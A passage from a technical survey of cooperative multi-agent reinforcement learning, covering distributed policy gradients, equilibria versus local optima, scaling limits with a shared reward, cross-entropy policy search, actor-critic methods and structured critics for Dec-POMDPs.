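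The theorem explains why changes in teammates' policies harm gradient learning less than independent Q-learning, whose estimates mix data from earlier versions of the team. A gradient learner uses each run only once, to estimate the gradient at the policies that produced it.

The central learner in the theorem is limited to the same product of separate policies. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this restriction with a meal in which one controller picks vodka or milk and the other picks pickles or cereal. The ideal diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal otherwise. Two controllers that randomise separately at those rates serve a mismatched meal 18% of the time. An unrestricted central controller could avoid the mismatches, but distributed gradient descent cannot.

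### A safe branch and a risky one

Peshkin and colleagues first tested the method on a game by Craig Boutilier in which both agents see the state. Agent 1 alone chooses between a safe branch, which gives the team a reward of 5 whatever happens next, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks $a$ or $b$, and the team receives 10 if they match and −10 if they do not.

Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 takes the risky branch, and let $q$ and $u$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 pick $a$ there. Leaving out discounting,

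$$V = 5(1-p) + 10p\,(2q-1)(2u-1).$$

The two best equilibria, each worth 10, have $p = 1$ and either $q = u = 1$ or $q = u = 0$. Poor equilibria, each worth 5, also exist wherever agent 1 always plays safe and $u$ lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. For these values of $u$, agent 1 can expect at most 5 from the risky branch, so it has no reason to change. Agent 2 has no reason to change either, because its choice doesn't affect the value when agent 1 plays safe.

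Learners who start at even odds head for these poor equilibria because the risky branch is then worth 0 on average, so agent 1 learns to avoid it. But Peshkin and colleagues compute each probability from adjustable weights with a softmax function, which never returns exactly 0. Agent 1 therefore still takes the risky branch occasionally, and each visit pushes both agents towards whichever match is already more likely. With exact gradients, the probability $p$ of taking the risky branch shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, so these small pushes eventually produce reliable matching from almost any starting point. Once the agents each pick the same action more than about 85% of the time, the risky branch is worth more than 5 and agent 1 returns to it.

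In all ten runs, the learners ended close to the maximum of 10. Their escape depended on agent 2 being indifferent. In the climbing game, however, an agent that moves away from $(b,b)$ while the other stays always loses reward, so gradient learning does not move the agents away from it.

### Equilibria and local optima

Peshkin and colleagues also state a theorem that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient descent. An equilibrium is strict if any change by a single agent lowers the value. Their proof shows that every partial derivative is zero at such a point and concludes that the point is a maximum because "the value decreases in every direction", but the definition guarantees a decrease only when a single agent changes its policy.

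The function $V = -x^2 - y^2 + 3xy$, where agent 1 controls $x$ and agent 2 controls $y$, is a counterexample. If $y = 0$, then $V = -x^2$, so agent 1 does strictly best at $x = 0$. The same holds for agent 2, so the origin is a strict equilibrium. But if both agents move together, with $x = y = s$, then $V = s^2$, which increases as they move away from the origin. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and gradient learners that start slightly off it along this line move further away.

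A two-round game with memoryless agents produces this function. Each agent presses one of two buttons in each round and observes nothing, so it uses the same probabilities both times. In the first round, the team earns 3 if the buttons match and loses 3 if they differ. In the second, it loses 1 for each agent that repeats its first choice and gains 1 for each that switches. Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 presses the first button minus the probability that it presses the second, and define $y$ likewise for agent 2. The expected total is $3xy - x^2 - y^2$. Pressing the two buttons with equal probability is a strict equilibrium worth 0, but the team earns 1 if both agents always press the same button. The theorem therefore fails for reactive policies, one of the policy classes for which the method was designed.

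It does hold when agents see the full state and store a separate probability for every state and action. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that every strict equilibrium is then deterministic and, in a team with a shared reward, is a strict local maximum of the value. At such an equilibrium, an agent can change its policy only by giving some probability to a worse action, which lowers the team's value in proportion to the size of the change. Any gain from two agents changing together is proportional to the product of their changes, so for small changes the loss is larger. In the quadratic example the proportional loss is zero, so the product determines whether the team gains. The original proof does not cover tables of probabilities, because it assumes that the equilibrium is not on the boundary of the parameter space, and deterministic policies always are on the boundary of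 such a table.

The same reasoning applies to finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs in which each agent keeps a separate row of probabilities for every observation history. No run uses a row twice, so the value is linear in each row, and a strict equilibrium must again be deterministic. The button game doesn't meet this condition because the agents use the same row in both rounds. Equilibria in which every action has positive probability are less stable. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that, in the fully observed setting, they are saddle points unless all policies are equally good.

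The poor equilibria of the coordination game are not strict. Nearly all of them are local optima, although Peshkin and colleagues say that all are. One exception is $p = 0$, $q = 1$, $u = 0.75$. Neither agent can gain there by changing its policy alone, but the value rises above 5 if agent 1 takes the risky branch slightly more often and agent 2 also picks $a$ slightly more often.

In the other direction, Peshkin and colleagues prove that some local optima are not equilibria. With agent 2's parameter fixed, the value may have two peaks as agent 1's parameter varies. A gradient learner can stop at the lower peak, although agent 1 could improve by jumping to the higher one. Other researchers have since found settings where this cannot happen:

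- With full observation and tabular policies, *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that the points where gradient learning stops are exactly the Nash equilibria, provided that every state is visited.
- When all agents must use the same strategy, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that any local optimum among such strategies is an equilibrium. They also identify broad classes of games where randomised optima become unstable if agents may change jointly and in different ways.

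An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, as in the tiger problem. In *Gradient play in stochastic games*, the bound on the number of steps grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. The bound for a central learner over joint actions grows with the product of those counts, but that learner provably finds the global optimum.

Guarantees under partial observability are recent and need further assumptions. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, prove that agents who learn independently and without communication reach an approximate equilibrium. Each agent acts on a fixed window of its recent history. The proof assumes transition independence, independent observations, and filter stability, meaning that the effect of old information on an agent's belief fades exponentially. The required data and computation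 then grow slightly faster than polynomially, but not exponentially with the number of agents.

### The soccer experiment

In their main experiment, Peshkin and colleagues put two learners against one opponent with a fixed strategy on a 6 × 5 soccer field. The learners started at random positions in the right half and the opponent in the left, and each player was equally likely to start with the ball. At every step a player could move in one of four directions, stay or pass, and the simulator carried out the actions in random order. A player who tried to enter an occupied cell stayed put, and the ball went to the player already there. A goal ended the game and was worth 1 or −1.

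Each learner saw who had the ball and whether each of its four neighbouring cells was open, occupied or off the field. That makes at most $3 \times 3^4 = 243$ different observations, compared with about 73,000 states. The learners did not know their own position, so they could not tell how far away the goal was. They used reactive policies with random action choices.

The learners played ten runs against each of three opponents. The random opponent chose its actions uniformly at random. The greedy one chased the player with the ball and ran for the goal whenever it had the ball. The defensive one ran to its own goal and stayed in front of it.

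Peshkin and colleagues compared the two gradient learners with a central Q-learner that chose both players' actions. When the Q-learner observed the whole field, it appeared to find the best joint policy, though slowly against the random opponent. When it had only the two players' local observations, it reached a good policy in some runs and a bad one in others. The gradient learners did considerably better than this restricted Q-learner, even though each had only its own player's observations.

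The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning by gradient, because the Q-learner's final policy was deterministic, whereas the gradient learners could randomise. Randomness can help agents without memory, for instance by stopping them from repeating a failed move every time they get the same observation. The experiment also did not show how close the learners came to optimal play, because computing the optimum was impractical.

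Removing the pass action made the learners clearly worse against the greedy and defensive opponents, so passing had been part of their success. It made no difference against the random opponent, probably because running straight for the goal was enough.

Peshkin and colleagues also gave the learners memory, in the form of four-node controllers, and saw no appreciable improvement, although they expected memory to matter on a larger field. In tests on other problems, Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, found that finite-state controllers consistently outperformed policies based on the current observation alone. Their problems included a ten-step tiger game, where remembering several sounds is clearly useful. They also bound the average distance from equilibrium by a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$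 updates, plus an error for what the controllers forget. Their theory does not cover the soccer learners, because it assumes that agents share some information while acting and know exactly how much better or worse each action is than average.

With two opponents, one greedy and one defensive, a central Q-learner with full observation would need about 95 million table entries. Peshkin and colleagues therefore compared four-node gradient learners only with the restricted Q-learner, and the gradient learners again did considerably better. In informal tests, they kept one defensive opponent and added greedy ones. Against more than two greedy opponents, the learners mostly ran to their own goal and stayed there. A team that neither scores nor concedes earns 0, which is better than losing. The tests could not show whether gradient search had missed a better policy. In a later comparison, gradient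 search of this kind did worse than a method based on rollouts.

### One reward for many agents

The equivalence theorem holds for any number of agents, but it does not give the number of runs they need. Suppose each of $n$ agents has one right and one wrong action, and the team's reward is the fraction of agents that choose correctly. An agent that switches to its right action raises the reward by $1/n$. If the others choose at random, their choices make the reward vary with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 100 agents, the effect is 0.01 and the noise is 0.05. The number of runs needed to detect the effect grows in proportion to the squared ratio of noise to effect, which is $n/4$.

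Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, used this game to prove a limit on every algorithm that sees only the team's reward. The reward has $n+1$ possible values, so after $m$ trials a deterministic learner has seen one of at most $(n+1)^m$ reward sequences and can output at most that many policies. If the right actions are assigned at random, any given policy gets 90% of them right with probability at most $e^{-0.32n}$. The learner therefore needs enough trials to make the number of possible policies comparable to $e^{0.32n}$. To come within 5% of the optimum in the worst case, it needs

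$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n - \log 4}{\log(n+1)}.$$

Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights with one trial a day, and suggest that learning could take on the order of 100,000 days. The formula guarantees a minimum of only about 2,800 days. Still, the number of trials needed grows almost in proportion to the number of agents, and using the same reward more cleverly cannot avoid this.

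Bagnell and Ng show that with a separate reward for each agent, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$. This result assumes that each agent directly affects only a few neighbours, that the learner knows who they are, and that exploration covers every local situation often enough. Their method pools the data to estimate a model and then solves that model, which may take a great deal of computation. The approach therefore has neither a single shared reward nor decentralised training.

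They also ran REINFORCE on a simulated ring of computers, in which a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed and each agent decides when to reboot. The number of samples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents when they learned from the team's reward, but stayed about the same up to more than 100 agents when they learned from neighbourhood rewards. Learning from neighbourhood rewards is not guaranteed to reach the best cooperative policy, because an agent that looks only at nearby rewards may ignore its effects further away.

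Noise from teammates remains a problem for current methods. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) found that the variance of one agent's gradient estimate in a one-step congestion game rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500. On a task where agents assign computing jobs to servers, they then compared their method with independent PPO and multi-agent PPO, which adds a critic trained on pooled information. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

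| Agents | Yang and Liu's method | Multi-agent PPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

The three methods performed comparably with two agents. Critics can reduce gradient noise, but the pooled critic gave no clear advantage with ten agents. Yang and Liu's method adds a signal showing whether each agent's action moves the system towards an efficient state, and it worked with up to 1,500 agents. An engineer has to supply the mathematical model that defines the efficient state, so the method is unsuitable where nobody has one.

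### Policy search without gradients

The cross-entropy method also shifts probability towards choices that did well, but it ranks whole policies instead of estimating a slope. Oliehoek, Kooij and Vlassis (2008), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Policy Search in Decentralized POMDPs*, keep a probability for every action after every observation history of every agent. Each iteration has four steps:

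1. Draw 50 deterministic joint policies from these probabilities.
2. Evaluate each one, either exactly from the model or by averaging 1,000 rollouts.
3. Keep the best five, discarding any that fall below the previous iteration's cut-off.
4. Move each probability a fifth of the way towards the share of the kept policies that chose that action.

If an action starts at probability 1/3 and four of the five best policies use it, its new probability is $0.8 \times 0.333 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.427$. The gradual change keeps early luck from eliminating an action. Errors in the rollouts matter only if they change which policies make the top five.

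On the tiger problem, Oliehoek and colleagues compared this search with the alternating best responses of Nair and colleagues. The table gives the average value over repeated starts, with the best value in brackets. The exact version ran for 50 iterations and the rollout version for 200.

| Horizon | Cross-entropy, exact | Cross-entropy, rollouts | Alternating best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.19 (5.19) | 5.19 (5.19) | −21.36 (5.19) |
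| 5 | −1.58 (4.58) | 2.50 (5.63) | −22.72 (7.03) |
| 8 | −98.23 (−80.09) | −31.30 (−21.21) | −16.20 (12.22) |

At horizon 3, every cross-entropy search found the optimum, while alternating best responses usually stopped at a poor equilibrium. At horizon 8, where there are about $2 \times 10^{243}$ joint policies, alternating best responses gave better results but averaged 29 minutes per start, compared with 80 seconds for the rollout version of cross-entropy search. On a larger problem in which two robots try to meet on a grid, only the rollout version produced policies for horizons 7 and 8. Oliehoek and colleagues suggested using cross-entropy search inside other algorithms that search large sets of policies, and did not present it as the best available planner.

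They ran the search centrally, but its updates can be divided among the agents, much as the gradient can, because each agent's new probabilities depend only on its own part of the five best policies. If the agents saw the same total rewards and changed policies on a fixed schedule, they could rank the policies identically and update separately without exchanging messages.

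## Two early actor-critic methods and what each assumes

Actor-critic methods reduce the noise that slows plain gradient learners such as those of Peshkin and colleagues. Zhang, Aberdeen and Vishwanathan (2007), in *Conditional Random Fields for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented an early actor-critic method for teams that needs no model of the world, but its agents exchange messages before every action. Melo (2008), in *Exploiting locality of interactions using a policy-gradient approach in multiagent learning*, presented another in which agents never exchange messages, but each must know the probabilities that govern the world.

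### The natural gradient

Both methods follow the natural gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced to reinforcement learning in 2001. An ordinary gradient depends on how the policy is parameterised. Suppose an agent picks the better of two actions with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\psi})$, and this action earns 1 point more than the other. The gradient with respect to $\psi$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. An agent that starts out almost always picking the wrong action therefore learns very slowly, even though the difference in reward is the same.

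The natural gradient is $F^{-1}\nabla V$, where

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)^{\top}\right]$$

is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. In the example, $F = p(1-p)$, so the natural gradient is 1 whatever the value of $p$.

Inverting $F$ is expensive when the policy has many parameters, but the right kind of critic makes it unnecessary. Let the advantage $A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$ be how much better an action is than the policy's average, and let the critic estimate it as $w \cdot \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)$. The weights $w$ that minimise the expected squared error satisfy

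$$F w = \mathbb{E}\left[A(h,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\right] = \nabla V,$$

so $w = F^{-1}\nabla V$. The critic's weights are themselves the natural gradient, and the actor only has to apply $\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha w$.

### A joint policy with links between agents

A conditional random field is a statistical model that assigns probabilities to a whole set of linked labels at once. Researchers had used it for tasks such as labelling sequences. Zhang and colleagues treat each agent as a node in such a model and its action as the label. The joint policy is

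$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{Z(\mathbf{o})} \exp\left(\sum_i \psi_i \cdot \phi_i(o_i, a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \psi_{ij} \cdot \phi_{ij}(\mathbf{o}, a_i, a_j)\right).$$

The node features $\phi_i$ describe one agent's observation and action. The edge features $\phi_{ij}$ describe the actions of two linked agents, for instance whether they match. Learning adjusts the weights $\psi$, and $Z(\mathbf{o})$ makes the probabilities of all joint actions sum to 1. Without edge features, the formula becomes a product of separate policies, as in the method of Peshkin and colleagues.

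With edge features, it no longer splits. Consider two traffic gates that can each open vertically or horizontally. The score gains 3 if both gates open in the same direction, 1 from gate 1's queue if gate 1 opens vertically, and 2 from gate 2's queue if gate 2 opens in the direction with more traffic waiting. Only gate 2 can see its queue.

| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Probability if gate 2's queue is horizontal | Probability if gate 2's queue is vertical |
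|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Vertical | 24.4% | 93.0% |
| Vertical | Horizontal | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Horizontal | Vertical | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Horizontal | Horizontal | 66.2% | 4.6% |

Gate 1 opens vertically 33% of the time in one case and 94% in the other, although its observation is the same in both. A Dec-POMDP does not allow this, because each agent must act on its local history alone. The gates could coordinate their random draws by agreeing on a seed in advance, but the seed would give gate 1 no information about gate 2's queue.

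To draw from this distribution, the agents pass messages. If gate 2's queue is horizontal, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Gate 2 sends gate 1 two numbers, the total weight of its own options for each action gate 1 might take. They are $e^3 + e^2 = 27.5$ for vertical and $1 + e^5 = 149.4$ for horizontal.
2. Gate 1 multiplies them by its own weights, $e^1$ and 1, which gives 74.7 and 149.4. It therefore draws vertical with probability $74.7/224.1 = 33\%$.
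3. Gate 1 sends back the action it drew, and gate 2 chooses in the light of it. If gate 1 drew horizontal, gate 2 does the same 99% of the time.

This is belief propagation. On a chain of agents, messages travel from one end to the other and back. On a grid, the links form loops, and the computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the grid into two trees, which have no loops. They sample the actions on one tree given those on the other, then swap the trees' roles and repeat.

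Learning needs the messages too. The gradient of $\log \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o})$ is the features of the chosen joint action minus their average over all joint actions, and computing this average takes the same kind of calculation. Each step of learning then goes as follows:

1. The agents sample a joint action and compute its gradient.
2. They add the gradient and their observations to a running trace in which older entries fade, so recent actions receive more credit for a reward.
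3. They act, then receive a reward and new observations.
4. A least-squares calculation over all experience so far yields weights for predicting value from observations, together with the natural gradient $w$.
5. The policy parameters move by $\alpha w$.

The calculation uses a single matrix covering every agent's parameters and observations, so training is centralised as well. It needs no transition or observation probabilities. The policies depend only on the latest observations, although Zhang and colleagues note that the features could include a history.

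### What the linked agents learned

The main test was a larger version of the gate example. Traffic enters an $n \times n$ grid of gates from the top and the left, with probability 0.5 at each entry point per step, and travels in a straight line. It moves only when every gate on its line is open in its direction, and each unit that gets through earns 1 point. Since there are $2n$ entry points, the best possible average is $n$ points per step. The linked agents reached this optimum on every grid size up to 10 × 10, although some runs failed at 10 × 10. Agents that learned independently did worse. On grids larger than 5 × 5, the linked agents avoided poor local optima only when the edge weights had a larger learning rate than the node weights.

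However, the gates can reach the optimum without messages. If they all start vertical and switch direction at every step, every queue empties every two steps and no traffic is lost. Each gate only has to remember its own last action. The experiment therefore shows that links helped memoryless agents learn to coordinate, but not that the task requires communication.

In the sensor test, eight sensors surround three cells in which two targets move. Each attempt to track a target loses 1 point, and at least three of the four sensors around a cell must track its target at the same time to hit it. Three hits capture a target and earn 10 points for each of the three sensors involved. The optimum is 42 points, which is 60 for two captures minus 18 for the tracking. An earlier method, in which neighbouring sensors averaged their Q values, scored less than 30. The linked sensors reached 42, and also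 reached the optimum with more targets or more cells.

The traffic-light test had up to 14 intersections along one main road. Both linked and independent learners soon found that giving the main road as much green time as possible works fairly well. The independent learners kept that policy, while the linked learners went on to learn the offsets between lights that let cars through with almost no waiting.

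But the independent learners in this test had no observations, whereas each linked intersection knew what its left-hand neighbour had done two steps earlier, the time a car takes to drive between them. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this extra information and not from choosing actions jointly. This kind of link also needs much less communication than the links in the grid. The neighbour has already acted when the intersection chooses its own action, so a delayed one-way message is enough.

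### Melo's separate beliefs

The agents in Melo's method send no messages. The method is designed for transition-independent problems, in which only agent $i$'s actions change its part of the state, with probabilities $P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)$. Robots driving around the same building roughly fit, since driving one robot does not move the others. Each robot's observations and the reward may still depend on every robot's position.

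Each agent keeps a separate belief about every team member's part of the state, including its own. After taking action $a_i$ and observing $o_i$, it updates the belief about itself by Bayes' rule:

$$b_i'(s_i') \propto O_i(o_i \mid s_i') \sum_{s_i} P_i(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)\, b_i(s_i).$$

It does the same for its teammates, but it cannot see their actions, so it assumes they choose the actions that would look best if the whole team could see the state. Melo expects these beliefs to be inaccurate much of the time but argues that this rarely matters, because robots that are far apart can ignore each other and robots close enough to collide can often sense each other.

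In Melo's test grid, two robots move among nine cells. Keeping a separate belief about each robot's position requires 18 probabilities, compared with 81 for a joint belief. Separate beliefs lose some accuracy, even for a robot that knows its partner's policy. For example, a robot that learns it has not collided can rule out every pair of equal positions, but two separate lists of probabilities cannot represent that.

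The starting policy comes from the fully observable version of the problem, in which every agent sees the state. Each agent computes the optimal values $Q^*(s, \mathbf{a})$ for that version and uses them as the initial parameters $\psi(s, \mathbf{a})$ of its policy:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid b) \propto \sum_{\mathbf{a}\ \text{containing}\ a_i} \exp\left(\sum_s b(s)\, \psi(s, \mathbf{a})\right).$$

Q-MDP, a standard shortcut for single agents, scores actions by $\sum_s b(s)Q^*(s,\mathbf{a})$. This amounts to assuming that the agent will see the true state after its next action, so the score includes no value for gathering information.

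In the tiger problem, this makes the agents open doors too early, which learning then has to correct. A team that could see the tiger would earn 20 points at every later step whatever it did now, so the shortcut compares only immediate rewards. When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the shortcut favours listening, which loses 2 points. After one sound, an agent is 85% sure which door hides the tiger, and opening the other door together appears to be worth $0.85(20) - 0.15(50) = 9.5$ points. But if both agents follow their own sounds, they earn −12.2 points on average, because 25.5% of the time they hear different sounds and lose 100 points by opening different doors.

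### Melo's actor and critic

The critic has two sets of weights. One set, $v$, estimates the value of a belief from features $\xi(b)$. The other, $w$, estimates the advantage of an action from $\phi = \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid b)$. After each step, the agent computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, v \cdot \xi(b') - v \cdot \xi(b)$$

and updates

$$v \leftarrow v + \beta\, \delta\, \xi(b), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \beta\,(\delta - w \cdot \phi)\,\phi.$$

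If $v$ is accurate, $\delta$ equals the advantage on average, so $w$ approaches the natural gradient. The actor then moves its parameters by $\alpha w$.

The actor has two learning rates, following Bowling and Veloso's "win or learn fast" scheme. The scheme compares the current policy with one whose parameters are the average of all past policy parameters. If the critic rates the current policy higher, the actor takes small steps, since the policy may be close to a local optimum. Otherwise it takes larger steps. Each agent runs its own actor and critic on its own observations and actions and the shared reward.

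Melo tested the method on two small problems. In the first, each robot has to reach the opposite corner of a 3 × 3 grid, and each move fails with probability 0.2. The team's reward is 20 when both robots have arrived, −10 when they collide and −1 at any other step. The robots observe only whether they have reached their goal, crashed or neither. The problem is transition-independent except that both robots return to the start once both have arrived, so a robot waiting in its corner moves only when its partner arrives.

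The second problem was the tiger problem, which Melo notes is not transition-independent. The agents learned for 10,000 steps on each problem, and Melo then measured their total discounted reward over 50 steps. The averages over 2,000 test runs were 34.0 on the grid and 11.0 on the tiger problem.

The tiger result is hard to interpret. The only run that Melo plots is negative, which is possible even with a positive average, because a single early mismatch loses 100 points. Melo also does not give the discount factor. Repeating the optimal three-step policy throughout the test would earn about 13 with a factor of 0.9, which would make 11.0 a good result, but about 28 with a factor of 0.95. Melo does not compare the method with any other and acknowledges that such small tests show little about its potential.

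Melo expected the method's computational requirements to grow only linearly with the number of agents, but the policy has one parameter for every combination of joint state and joint action. On the grid, each agent has $81 \times 16 = 1{,}296$ parameters with two robots, 46,656 with three and about 60 million with five. Solving the fully observable problem to obtain the starting policy involves a table of the same size.

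### Is it model-free, and was it the first?

Melo's agents learn their policies from experience, but they need a model to do it. The belief updates use the transition and observation probabilities, and computing $Q^*$ requires the transition probabilities and rewards of the whole problem. An agent could estimate $Q^*$ by ordinary Q-learning in a simulator that reveals the state, but it would still need the transition and observation probabilities to update its beliefs. The agents share no information during learning, so training is decentralised in that respect, provided that every agent already has the model.

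Peshkin and colleagues published a learning algorithm for Dec-POMDPs eight years before Melo's, although Melo describes the later method as the first, to the best of Melo's knowledge, and does not cite theirs. Their algorithm did not need a model, and its agents saw neither the full state nor each other's actions. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004, online since 2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, had already described Peshkin and colleagues' algorithm as a way to approximate solutions to Dec-POMDPs when the agents do not know the model. Yagan and Tham (2007), in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Optimal Control*, also applied reinforcement learning to a problem they explicitly called a Dec-POMDP.

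The claim makes more sense given the work Melo was building on. In a short abstract from the year before, *Policy gradient approach to multi-robot learning* (2007), Melo contrasts the approach with a policy gradient method for team games in which the agents observe the joint state or joint actions. The narrower claim that Melo was the first to combine a natural actor-critic with separate beliefs in transition-independent problems may well be correct.

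### What independence buys

The drop from NEXP-complete to NP-complete depends on independent observations as well as independent transitions, in a problem where the agents' combined observations determine the state. Goldman and Zilberstein show that, under these conditions, teammates' observations carry no information about agent $i$'s part of the state. Agent $i$'s own observation must therefore reveal that part completely, so the agent has no further use for its history.

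For a robot that sees which of nine cells it is in, a local policy over ten steps is a table with 90 entries, while a policy based on observation histories would need about 436 million. A computer can evaluate a joint policy made of these small tables in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP. It remains NP-hard because the joint reward couples the agents' choices. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still lists this class as NP-complete.

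Some problems with a shared goal are easier still. If two robots have to meet at one fixed place and every move carries the same penalty, each can take the quickest route there. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that this case is P-complete. If there are several possible meeting places, the robots can work out the best route to each and choose the best pair of routes, as long as neither would ever gain by changing its destination on the way.

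Small departures from independence can remove the advantage. In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein (2009) show that the problem is NEXP-complete when agents see their own local states exactly and have separate rewards, but one agent must sometimes finish a task before another can do its own. The problem becomes easier, at worst NP-hard, if the number of such dependencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. They also prove that separate rewards alone do not make the problem easier, since it stays NEXP-complete when the agents can affect each other's transitions and observations.

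Real robots do get in each other's way, though usually only in a few places. Melo and Veloso (2011), in *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions*, describe two robots that must pass through the same narrow doorway. There are $21 \times 21 = 441$ joint positions, but the robots need to coordinate in only nine of them, where each is in the doorway or next to it. Inside this area the robots can see each other or communicate, and elsewhere each acts alone. Melo and Veloso also present an algorithm with which agents learn where they need to coordinate. This approach is more realistic than assuming full transition independence, but it relies on shared information in the places where a team without communication would have the most trouble.

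### Networks of agents

A networked distributed POMDP adds a further kind of structure, a reward that is a sum over small groups of agents. Each agent's transitions and observations depend on its own state and actions, and on an outside state that no agent controls, such as the positions of targets. Zhang and Lesser (2011), in *Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Networked Distributed POMDPs*, use this structure to divide up the learning. They approximate the team's Q function by a sum of smaller ones, $\sum_l Q_l(h_l, a_l)$, where $h_l$ and $a_l$ are the combined histories and actions of group $l$. One agent in each group updates

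$$Q_l(h_l, a_l) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q_l(h_l, a_l) + \alpha\left[r_l + \gamma\, Q_l(h_l', a_l^*)\right].$$

Here $r_l$ is the group's own reward, and $a_l^*$ is the group's part of the joint action that is best for the whole team, which may not be the best action for the group.

Their example has four sensors in a row, with a location between each pair of neighbours. Two neighbours that scan the same location earn 50, 60 and 50 points for the three locations in order. Independent learners settle on the middle location and earn 60, although the team could earn 100 from the two outer ones. To find the better choice, the sensors pass messages about the best total they could achieve. Leaving aside scanning costs, the message from sensor 1 gives sensor 2 a value of 50 for scanning location 1 and 0 for scanning location 2. The message from sensor 3 gives 50 for location 1, because sensors 3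 and 4 can then scan location 3 together, and 60 for location 2, because sensor 3 can scan it with sensor 2. Sensor 2 adds the values for each location, gets 100 and 60, and chooses location 1.

This max-sum procedure finds the best joint action when the network has no loops, and it often works well when it has some. Zhang and Lesser prove that their learning method converges to the optimal policy for a team that can communicate, provided that action choices are exact, the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, and each group's combined observations reveal the outside state.

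The sensor networks in their experiments did not meet that last condition. On a 15-sensor network with a horizon of 10, their method still outperformed a leading offline planner's policies after about a hundredth of the planner's computing time, even with one round of messages per decision. On a 25-sensor grid, where the planner could not handle even a horizon of two, the method earned almost twice as much reward as independent learners over horizons of up to 100.

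Zhang and Lesser note that the comparison with the planner is indirect, because the planner's policies work without communication. Independent learners, which also do not communicate, did much worse than the planner on the 15-sensor network, although they sometimes matched it on smaller problems with short horizons. In a follow-up, *Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2013), they write that when communication is limited, coordinating every action across the whole system takes more of it than most applications allow.

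### Using the structure only in training

More recent work uses the structure to decide what information agents share while learning, so that they can still act alone afterwards. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from three graphs that record which agents affect each other's states, observe each other and affect each other's rewards. They combine these into a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which variables directly influence which others and has a copy of each variable for every time step. Tracing the arrows back from agent $i$'s future rewards gives the set of agents that can affect them. Agent $i$'s critic needs information only about these agents, and leaving out the rest causes no error.

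Each actor then learns from the critics of all the agents whose rewards it can affect. This removes much of the noise from sharing a reward with irrelevant teammates. Syed and Bai prove that the resulting gradient estimate has lower total variance than one based on a critic for the whole team, provided both critics are unbiased and the smaller one is at least as precise.

Even a few direct links can connect everyone over time. In a row of rooms, for example, the first room's temperature affects the second after one step and the third after two. When the sets become too large, Syed and Bai follow the arrows back only a few steps. They tested both versions on warehouses that exchange stock and on a two-storey building with 20 temperature zones per floor. The table gives average rewards late in training, and values closer to zero are better.

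| Task | Exact dependencies | Shortened dependencies | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 warehouses | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| 40 warehouses | −13.7 | −13.7 | −14.7 |
| 40 temperature zones | −161 | −174 | −356 |

The difference on nine warehouses is small compared with the variation between runs. The advantage was much larger in the building, where each zone's critic could omit the other floor. MADDPG, a widely used method whose critics take in every agent's observations and actions, scored −1,312 there. With 40 warehouses in a ring, every warehouse eventually affects every other, so the exact version included all of them. The shortened version learned faster and reached almost the same reward.

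Syed and Bai's agents need a simulator but not the transition probabilities, and they send no messages while acting. But the method requires a separate reward for each agent during training and advance knowledge of the three graphs. The agents' observations are also more informative than in many Dec-POMDPs, since each agent sees its own state and those of certain neighbours without noise.

*Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of decomposition from the more common practice of splitting up a critic network that learns from a single team reward. The common practice needs no knowledge of who affects whom, but the parts it produces may not match any real division of the problem. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) also uses local rewards, but lets the links change with the agents'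 states. Agents can then infer from their observations which teammates can affect them next, as two robots might when approaching the same doorway.

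## Planning from a simulator: rollout sampling and Monte Carlo EM

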